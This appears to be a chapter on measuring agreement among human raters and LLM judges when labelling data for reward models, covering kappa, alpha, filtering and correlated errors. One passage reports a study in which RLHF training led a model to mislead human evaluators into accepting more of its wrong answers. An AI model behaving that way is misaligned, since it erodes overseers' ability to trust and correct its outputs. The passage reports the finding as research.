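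Sometimes the annotation form causes the disagreement. Rair and colleagues studied a task in which experts had to put each sentence from commercial documents into a single category, such as performance, brand value or safety, according to why it might persuade a buyer. The researchers replaced this choice with nine yes-or-no questions, three for each persuasive category. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any of these categories fitted more than one, so two experts who had put such a sentence in different categories might both have been right. The answers also showed that a few questions caused most of the split votes. A split vote could still mean either that the question was vague or that people legitimately differed, and Rair and colleagues leave that judgment to the task designer.

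### Asking the same rater again

The rate at which raters agree cannot show whether their disagreements are noise or information. Suppose raters compare pairs of responses, one response in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks the wrong one 21% of the time. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%.

Now suppose that raters differ only in taste. On half of the pairs 90% of people prefer the same response, and on the other half only 60% do. Two raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the lopsided pairs and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the close ones. The average is again 67%, so the agreement rate can be the same whether the disagreement is all error or all taste.

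Collecting more votes on each pair doesn't reliably distinguish error from taste. With 100 raters, error would split the votes about 79 to 21 on every pair, while taste would split them either 90 to 10 or 60 to 40, so a developer could tell these two examples apart. But some pairs are harder than others. If raters chose wrongly 10% of the time on easy pairs and 40% of the time on hard ones, error would produce the same splits as taste.

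Asking the same person again after she has forgotten her first answer helps distinguish random error from stable taste. If her errors are random, she makes new ones the second time and repeats her earlier choice on only 67% of the pairs, whereas with a stable taste she repeats it on all of them.

Researchers who study language data seldom check whether annotators give the same answer when they label an item again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this consistency, more than half of them on machine translation. In most cases the annotators saw the repeated items in the same session, when they could easily have remembered their answers. The two papers that compared different intervals between labelings both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

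Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and labeled them again two weeks later. On average, two workers agreed with each other on 66.7% of items, and a worker agreed with her own earlier label on 74.2%. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of her labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few careless people could not have caused the inconsistency.

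On the offensive-language task, which had only two labels, workers agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3%. As a rough model, suppose each worker has a settled answer for every item but randomly departs from it 15% of the time. A worker would then repeat her own label about 74% of the time, and two workers with identical settled answers would agree just as often. For agreement between workers to fall to 68%, their settled answers would have to differ on about one item in eight. Under these assumptions, about four-fifths of the disagreement between workers would remain even if their settled answers were identical.

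That share is probably higher than on ordinary data, since Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Still, such a share makes it hard to assume that disagreement on a subjective task mostly reflects stable points of view. The two tasks that researchers usually consider subjective, offensive language and sentiment, did not differ consistently from the two they consider objective.

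People who know a task well can also have low self-agreement. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label the function of each episode, three times over periods of up to ten months. The expert had invented the seven labels, but kappa between attempts was only 0.17 to 0.29. With a single expert, this is only an illustration, but unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain the low agreement.

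However, a changed answer can reflect learning rather than noise. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters identified techniques of social influence in texts, and labeled some of the texts both before and after the main part of the work. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha, against about 0.32 with each other. If they had learned anything in between, some of their labels should have changed. Experts' agreement with each other rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, while non-experts' stayed the same, which weakly suggests that the experts were learning.

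In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores. The annotators may have come to share an understanding of the scale, but many of the texts were chosen because their original scores were far apart, and some of those gaps would have shrunk by chance alone.

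Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving raters 5 to 8% of their items twice, at least 20 items apart and preferably in different sessions. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. The repeats would show which labels are unstable, but not whether a rater had made a mistake, had no preference, or had changed her mind for a good reason.

Stable labels are also ambiguous, because they can come from mistaken beliefs as well as from taste. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is probably subjective when raters agree with themselves but not with each other. Suppose, though, that one of two answers about sleep recommends a glass of wine at bedtime. Alcohol makes people drowsy but disturbs their sleep later in the night. A rater who believes that a nightcap helps will choose that answer every time she sees it. If 10% of raters held a mistaken belief of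 this kind on one half of the pairs and 40% did on the other half, two raters would agree 67% of the time and every rater would agree with herself completely, the same figures that stable differences in taste produced.

People also find it hard to identify the causes of disagreement by reading the items. Abercrombie and colleagues had two postdoctoral researchers mark items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Kappa between the two ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their final judgments had no significant relationship with how consistent the crowdworkers had been. The labels alone don't show whether a rater's choice reflects a mistaken belief or a taste. A developer could show the rater the evidence about alcohol and see whether she changes her choice, but nobody has comparable evidence for many of the questions raters disagree about.

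## What agreement coefficients measure

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 chatbot responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and their marks match on 84. Their raw agreement is 84%, but two people who marked the responses without reading them would also match on some by chance. An agreement coefficient is a statistic that tries to correct for this. Statisticians have proposed several, which differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

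### Correcting for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced Cohen's kappa in 1960. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa's numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and its denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is negative when the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

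To calculate Pₑ, Cohen assumed that each rater uses each label as often as they actually did, but assigns labels without regard to the items. If both raters marked half the responses acceptable, they would both say "acceptable" on 25% of items by chance and both "unacceptable" on another 25%, so Pₑ is 0.5. If they agreed on 84% of items, kappa is (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

For preference labels, kappa adds no information to raw agreement if raters see the two responses in random order and cannot call a tie. They will then choose each side about half the time, so Pₑ is about 0.5 and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. The 63 to 77% agreement in the early OpenAI and Anthropic studies would become a kappa of 0.26 to 0.54.

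Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives larger gaps between ratings a larger penalty:

κ (weighted) = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement)

Researchers often use quadratic weights, which square the gap between two ratings, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. This makes sense for ratings of a single response, but less sense for preferences. On a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), −1 is as far from 1 as it is from −3, so both disagreements count equally. But if a reward model is trained only on which response won, ratings of −1 and 1 give it contradictory labels, while ratings of −1 and −3 give it the same label.

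Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the method to more than two raters, who can be different people for each item. Pₒ becomes the average agreement over all pairs of raters on an item. For Pₑ, Joseph Fleiss pooled everyone's labels. If label j makes up a share pⱼ of the pool, the expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares, Σpⱼ².

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead of agreement:

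α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between all pairs of labels in the pool, whether or not they belong to the same item. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For example, two category labels can score 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, while two ratings can be scored by their squared difference.

| Coefficient | What counts as chance | Data it suits |
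|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater keeps her own label frequencies but ignores the items | Two raters, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | The same | Two raters, ordered ratings |
| Fleiss' kappa | All raters draw from one pool of labels | Three or more raters, unordered categories, equal number of labels per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All raters draw from one pool of labels, with a correction for small samples | Any number of raters, most kinds of label, missing labels allowed |

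Pooling matters when one rater is stricter than the other. If the first rater accepts 70 of 100 responses and the second accepts only 30 of those 70, they match on 60. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own frequencies, so expected agreement is 42% and kappa is 0.31. In the pooled labels, "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are equally common, so expected agreement is 50%, and Fleiss' method and Krippendorff's alpha both give about 0.20. Cohen's kappa would also be 0.20 if each rater accepted 50 responses and they still matched on 60. For the same number of matches, Cohen's kappa is therefore higher when the raters differ in strictness. Alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, which is why it was so low for the psychiatrists whose average scores were far apart.

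*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these statistics, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters who sort every item into categories. This is approximately true if both raters use each label at the same rate, but not in general, as the example of the strict rater shows.

### When one label dominates

Suppose two other raters also match on 84 of 100 responses, but each of them marks 90 responses acceptable.

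| | Both accept | Only the first accepts | Only the second accepts | Both reject | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater accepts 50 | 42 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Each rater accepts 90 | 82 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |

Two raters who each accept 90% of responses at random will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. The observed agreement of 84% is only two points higher. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this a paradox in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990), and researchers now often call it the prevalence problem.

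The low kappa is still a reason for concern. In a companion paper the same year, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement separately for each label. The two raters in the second row used "unacceptable" 20 times in total, and only 4 of those uses matched, so their agreement on that label is 20%. Their agreement on "acceptable" is 91%, while agreement in the first row is 84% for both labels. A developer who wants raters to catch unacceptable responses should worry about the second pair, even though their raw agreement is just as high.

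But kappa also has limited credibility here, because it makes the same chance correction for a careful rater who reads 100 responses and accepts the 90 good ones as for one who accepts 90% without reading. Other corrections give very different results. Bennett's S (1954) assumes that every label is equally likely and is 0.68 for both rows. Gwet's AC1, which James recommends considering when labels are very unbalanced, is 0.80 for the second row, because its expected agreement there is only 18%. The same 100 pairs of labels therefore give 0.11, 0.68 or 0.80, depending on the formula. None of these formulas is based on evidence about how raters behave when they are unsure.

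The problem also arises in data for reward models. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge answers to questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For the 1,139 responses that attempted an answer, the judges decided whether the answer was faithful (supported by the legal passages supplied with the question) and whether it was correct according to a reference answer.

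| | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |

Franzone and colleagues explain the low kappa for faithfulness by noting that 86% of the labels were "fully supported", which raised the expected agreement. This explains why kappa is so far below the raw agreement, but not why it is lower for faithfulness than for correctness. Expected agreement was the same for both, and the judges disagreed more about faithfulness. Kappa divides by the difference between perfect and expected agreement, here only 25.3 percentage points, so a gap of 9.9 points in raw agreement becomes a gap of 0.39 in kappa. With an expected agreement of 50%, the same raw figures would have given kappas of 0.69 for faithfulness and 0.88 for correctness.

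Weighted kappa for ratings falls when most items get similar scores. In the published HelpSteer2 data (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), weighted kappa is 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.428 for coherence. Nearly all the responses were coherent, and the standard deviation of the scores was 0.65 points for coherence against 1.27 for helpfulness. With quadratic weights, expected disagreement is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it was only about a quarter as large for coherence. Multiplying expected disagreement by one minus kappa, which is the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, suggests that the raters' coherence scores were closer together than their helpfulness scores. This calculation is rough because the standard deviations describe the combined scores, not each rater's own.

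### What counts as good agreement

Papers often describe coefficients using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these divisions and called them arbitrary. Fleiss later proposed a different scale, on which anything from 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good. Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Depending on the guideline they follow, researchers could therefore call a coefficient of 0.65 substantial, call it fair to good, or discard the data.

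Researchers still use Landis and Koch's scale. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether texts were relevant to various social categories. They agreed on 90.6% of the texts for age and 89.6% for body weight, but kappa was 0.812 for age, which is "almost perfect" on the scale, and 0.690 for weight, which is only "substantial". The paper attributes the lower kappa to a difference in how often the two annotators used the label. But at the same raw agreement, such a difference tends to raise Cohen's kappa, as in the example of the strict rater. A better explanation is that the labels for weight were less balanced, since the published figures imply an expected agreement of about 66% for weight and 50% for age.

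Kappa also depends on the number of labels. If two raters each choose the right label 85% of the time, and their errors fall evenly on the other labels, kappa will be 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, but on Landis and Koch's scale their agreement is moderate with two labels and substantial with ten.

### Raising a coefficient without better judgment

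Labels can also reach a high coefficient because of how researchers processed them after the raters had finished. In HelpSteer2, for example, two extra raters scored a response if the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection.

Wang and colleagues then worked with the labeling company to clarify the instructions, kept only the three closest scores for each response, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Finally, they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining scores were still more than two points apart, and kappa reached 0.791. Overall, they and the company excluded about half of the annotations.

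Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 on all the annotations, less than half the published 0.791. This comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering because the 0.791 is for scores of single responses, while the 0.389 appears to be for the difference between a rater's two scores, which combines the errors in both.

A companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), allows a fairer comparison because it includes preferences that raters gave directly on a scale from −3 to 3. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the three closest preferences for each pair of responses and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still spread over more than two points. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. The researchers conclude that removing outliers is an effective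 way to improve agreement, and that the final figure suggests "good reliability of our collected data".

The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. If five people choose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three will always make the same choice, so a researcher who keeps the three most similar labels will find perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. HelpSteer2-Preference has six grades of preference and often only three raters per pair, so its filter is much weaker, but the filter still raises measured agreement. Its second step removes the largest disagreements, which quadratic weights penalize most. The 0.878 accurately describes how similar the remaining labels are, but the 0.489 is a much better guide to how well new raters would agree on the same pairs.

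Filtering may still be a good idea, since some outliers will have been mistakes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged in *HelpSteer2* that some differences could come from subjectivity or individual preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same filter for the third dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890 and credit it to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and contested samples. They give no figure for the raw labels, so readers cannot tell how much each measure contributed.

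Clearer instructions can raise a coefficient whether or not they improve the labels. In HelpSteer2, raters had been unsure whether a response's coherence depended on the earlier conversation, a question the instructions needed to settle. But an instruction to prefer the longer response would also produce near-perfect agreement. *What About Emotions?* (2025), a study of emotions in app reviews, revised its guidelines between rounds of annotation and set a minimum kappa of 0.60. A threshold like this tempts researchers to write rules that are easy to follow, even if they don't capture the emotion.

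Adding pairs with an obviously bad response raises kappa as well as raw agreement. Suppose raters agree on 95% of pairs in which one response is obviously bad and on 60% of pairs in which both are decent. If half the pairs are of each kind, overall agreement is 77.5% and kappa is about 0.55. If 90% of the pairs include an obviously bad response, the same raters agree 91.5% of the time, and kappa is 0.83.

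Stronger preference ratings have a similar effect on weighted kappa. HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. The multilingual raters came from a different company and gave milder preferences, with a standard deviation of 1.70, against 2.04 for the general raters. If both groups had disagreed by the same amount, the smaller spread alone would have lowered kappa to about 0.85, so the multilingual raters probably didn't disagree any more than the general raters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the general raters' company may have trained them, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments.

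### Using coefficients well

Coefficients are most informative when everything except the raters or the instructions stays the same. If a developer gives the same 200 pairs to two groups, or to comparable groups before and after rewriting a guideline, a difference in kappa probably reflects a difference in how people judged. Comparing kappa across datasets is much riskier. James warns that scores from different coefficients are not always comparable, and cites a review by Klie and colleagues of 591 language datasets, in which many papers reported kappa without considering label imbalance or sample size.

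James advises choosing a coefficient according to the type of label, the number of raters and whether some labels are missing. Wang and colleagues said they used Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 because few of its roughly 1,000 raters had labeled many of the same responses. Krippendorff's alpha would have suited the data better by James's criteria, because it allows for missing labels and doesn't require two fixed raters.

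James also recommends confidence intervals, which show how imprecise an estimate from a small sample can be. For the two pairs of raters who matched on 84 of 100 responses, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.82 for the pair with balanced labels and −0.14 to 0.36 for the pair who each accepted 90 responses. The second interval includes zero, so the data can't show whether that pair agreed better than chance.

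Coefficients can also measure how consistent raters are with themselves. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators answered five questions twice. They repeated their answers 82% of the time on average, and their weighted kappa was 0.69, but five questions are too few for a precise estimate.

To find out what raters disagree about, researchers need the full table of who gave which label. *What About Emotions?* used such a table for each pair of annotators to look for emotions that they regularly confused, which were then discussed at a meeting after each batch.

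Researchers can also check whether disagreements affect the training data. Franzone and colleagues used their judges' labels to build 1,220 preference pairs, then rebuilt the pairs from the labels of the other judges. The same response won in 91.7% of cases, and the result reversed in only 1.2%. They conclude that the pairs are largely robust to the choice of judge. But 957 of the pairs depended only on whether a response had attempted an answer, which the judges almost never disagreed about, and 99.8% of those pairs kept the same winner. By subtraction, only about 62% of the other 263 pairs, most of which depended on faithfulness, kept theirs. The low kappa for faithfulness was a better indication of how often these winners would change than the overall figure of 91.7%.

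## Why agreement is weak evidence that labels are correct

A developer with clear instructions, several raters and a high coefficient would like to conclude that the labels are correct, and some researchers have drawn that conclusion directly. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005), in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, quote a 1997 manual for labeling conversations that used kappa to "assess labelling accuracy". The reasoning has three steps:

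1. Raters who track the target agree with each other.
2. These raters agree with each other.
3. So these raters track the target.

Raters agree when they all label an item correctly, but they also agree when they all make the same mistake. Agreement is therefore evidence of correct labels only if we also assume that raters do not share mistakes.

Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct when there are fewer ways to be wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, explain that people take agreement as a sign of correctness because an item has many wrong answers and only one right one, so raters who are wrong ought to give different answers. This reasoning has some force in their own study, where raters chose among the dictionary senses of a word and a mistaken rater often had several wrong senses to choose from. A preference label without ties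 has only one wrong answer, so two raters who both choose the worse response always agree, and agreement statistics give them the same credit as two raters who both choose the better one.

The first step also holds only if each item has one right answer. If the labels are meant to record what each rater likes, two raters can both answer accurately and still disagree.

### What agreement rules out

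Suppose one response in every pair really is better, and two raters agree on a share *a* of the pairs. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they are both right on a share *c* of all the pairs, their average accuracy is

c + (1 − a)/2

When two raters give different answers, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a fraction *a* of pairs, their average accuracy is therefore at most (1 + *a*)/2. For two raters who agree on 67% of pairs, this maximum is 83.5%. One of them could be right every time, but then the other would be right only 67% of the time. The same maximum applies to questions with more than two options.

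The raters might be wrong on every pair they agree on, in which case *c* is zero and their average accuracy is at its minimum, (1 − a)/2.

| Raw agreement | Lowest possible average accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 16.5% | 79% | 83.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 90% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 97% | 97.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The third column shows accuracy if the two raters are equally accurate, are right more often than wrong, and make independent errors. These assumptions put accuracy near the top of the possible range. Anyone who takes 95% agreement to mean roughly 97% accuracy is making these assumptions, perhaps without realizing it.

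Low agreement is therefore evidence that some labels are wrong when there is a true answer. A developer who needs labels that are 90% accurate can reject any set with raw agreement below 80%, without knowing any of the correct answers. High agreement doesn't show that labels are accurate, because raters who always agree could have any level of accuracy.

This limit applies to raw agreement, not to chance-adjusted coefficients, which can be low even for accurate raters when one label dominates. If one answer is right on 95% of items, two raters who are each 90% accurate and make independent errors have a kappa of only about 0.25. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that high chance-adjusted agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for high-quality labels.

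When raters make the same mistakes, they also agree more often, but the labels they agree on are less likely to be correct. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the labels they agree on are correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 84% of pairs, but only 86% of those labels are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on everything and 80% of the labels are correct, so the second rater adds no information.

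### Condorcet's theorem and the Dawid-Skene model

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the idea that adding raters makes labels more accurate to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under this theorem, if every voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the accuracy of a majority vote increases with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

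The table compares two groups of raters who each answer 70% of questions correctly, where every question has two possible answers. In the first group, each rater has a 70% chance of being right on every question. In the second, each rater is right 90% of the time on the easy questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% of the time on the rest, which mislead most people.

| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, all items equally hard | Majority accuracy, some items misleading |
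|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 71% |
| 25 | 98% | 66% |
| Very many | 100% | 60% |

A very large panel in the second group gets every easy item right and every misleading one wrong, so it does worse than a single rater. The raters' errors fall on the same items even though they don't copy each other. Two raters agree on 70% of items in the second group and 58% in the first, yet the second group's majority is less accurate.

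A more sophisticated method gives some raters more weight than others. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model for combining patient histories taken by several doctors. Without any known answers, it estimates how common each true answer is, how often each rater gives each label when a particular answer is true, and how likely each answer is for each item. A program can start by treating the majority vote as correct, estimate each rater's error rates on that basis, use those rates to recalculate the probable answers, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

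A simplified version shows how anyone can estimate error rates without an answer key. If two raters have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on a two-way question and make independent errors, their agreement *a* satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. The researcher only has to assume that the raters are right more often than wrong.

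Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the model's answer differs from the majority vote. Two raters put an item in category 1, and a third puts it in category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1, and the first two raters mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1. The third rater is more reliable. For each category, the model multiplies the proportion of items in that category by the probability that each rater would give the label they gave. The result is an 89% chance that the item belongs to category 2. This calculation is valid only if the raters' errors are independent.

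When annotators' errors aren't independent, the model can rank less accurate annotators above more accurate ones. Suppose Ann and Bea always give the same answers and are right 70% of the time, while Cal is right 90% of the time and makes his errors independently of theirs. Ann and Bea agree on 100% of items, and each agrees with Cal on 66%. Solving the three equations gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for Ann and Bea and only 66% for Cal. Whenever Cal disagreed with the other two, the model would choose their answer and assign it a probability of 100%.

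Passonneau and Carpenter used the full model on 45 words, with labels from up to 25 crowdworkers for each use of a word. The model assigned high certainty to most labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional method. This is a good reason not to discard a dataset just because its coefficient is low. But the certainty depends on the assumption that annotators make errors independently, and Passonneau and Carpenter warn that hard items can violate it. In a dataset that one of them helped to build, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

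### Mistakes that people share

Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure how often raters share mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) uses two such tasks and cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. If most raters share these preferences, they will agree more often, whether or not the answer they prefer is correct.

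In one task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34. Two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with the true answer. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between their verdicts would have been only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Much of their agreement must have come from something other than correctness, probably in part from checking programs in similar ways. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they would tend to approve the same incorrect programs, those that failed only on unusual inputs.

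In the other task, people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues trained the model with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments. Training raised people's approval of the model's answers by 6 percentage points but barely improved the model's accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

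Raw agreement would hardly have revealed this change. If every wrong answer had been equally convincing, two people would have agreed on whether a wrong answer was correct 52% of the time before training and 55% afterwards. But a large panel would have voted to reject the wrong answers before training and to accept them afterwards. The model was small even for 2024 and the raters had little time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer systems. The mechanism is more general, because training on approval favors whatever errors people fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to concentrate the errors in AI-generated research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

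Testing a model on more labels from the same raters may not expose shared mistakes either. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated 3,000 items with known true labels and corrupted the labels to imitate human errors. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels, then tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the corrupted and the true labels.

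When the errors were random, the network learned well even from labels with a low kappa. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, because some of its correct predictions conflicted with errors in the test labels. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same bias, some of its errors were counted as correct. Measured accuracy could then exceed true accuracy even at levels of kappa that researchers usually accept. In one case, where the feature was only weakly related to the true label, this happened at a kappa above 0.8. The simulation is very simple, with one feature and five labels, but it shows why no single cutoff for kappa can guarantee good training data.

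### Panels of model judges

Developers increasingly use several language models as judges, often from different companies, hoping that their mistakes will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. This baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. But more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

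Shared errors also distort scores when a model acts as a judge. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and underrated more accurate ones because they could not give credit for correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel of nine models was worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

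k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene model was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than the 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

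An "error" in this experiment is a departure from the majority view of 100 people, which may itself be mistaken. If most people make the same mistake on an item, that mistake is counted as the correct answer. Kohli's comparison with human panels, which appeared to be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, therefore cannot show that people share fewer errors than models. But the result for models doesn't depend entirely on this definition. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. Their majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, and the best single judge on 95.5%.

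More recent models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from the second version of RewardBench. All three were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By Kohli's formula, their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones.

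Errors in the benchmark could explain some of this correlation. Suppose 5% of its reference labels were wrong, and each judge was really right 97% of the time and made independent errors. Good judges would usually all disagree with a wrong label, which would count as a shared mistake. Each judge would appear about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.59, close to what Hossain and colleagues found. The 5% is an assumption, but Kohli avoided the second version of RewardBench because language models had helped produce its reference labels in several categories. Hossain and colleagues did find that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this only for weaker judges. Those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

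Judges need to be accurate as well as independent, since one who flips a coin makes perfectly independent errors but contributes nothing. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, whose errors were quite different. This panel of eleven was worth 3.8 votes, but its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for the three models above.

Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper suggests several explanations, including shared training, unstated conventions in the human labels and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish between them.

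Researchers sometimes interpret agreement differently for people and models. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used agreement to measure the quality of human labels. But when they found that language models agreed with each other more than people did, they suggested that the models might be biased and lack diversity. In either group, high agreement could reflect good labels or bias and a lack of diversity, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

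In their human data, the same 33 people rated responses one at a time and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between people was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. But the preference implied by a person's ratings matched the same person's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer. The two formats therefore often produced different labels despite similar agreement, and agreement alone can't establish which format measured quality better.

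### When agreement is a useful screen

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness unless raters share all their mistakes. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed, but on only 63.1% of the others. A developer who can check only a few labels would find more errors by checking the disputed items, though unanimous labels can also be wrong.

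Agreement and accuracy can also improve together. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers answer questions and then let them revise an earlier answer, either their own or another worker's. In one task, workers read a film review and guessed the score out of ten that went with it. In another, they chose which of four explanations best matched a given answer to a math problem.

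| Task | Measure | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Average squared error | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Film reviews | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.819 | 0.892 |
| Math explanations | Average accuracy | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Math explanations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.685 | 0.731 |

We would expect this if the workers had corrected slips, since slips reduce both accuracy and agreement. But some workers had seen another person's answer before giving their second one, so the later answers were not independent. Part of the increase in agreement could come from workers adopting each other's answers, including wrong ones.

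Workers also seem to have shared some mistakes on their first attempts at the math task. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the three wrong explanations, 83% accuracy would have produced an alpha of about 0.60, but the actual alpha was 0.685. Some questions probably misled several people at once. The rise in accuracy is good evidence that revision helped, but Tao and colleagues could measure it only because they had the right answers.

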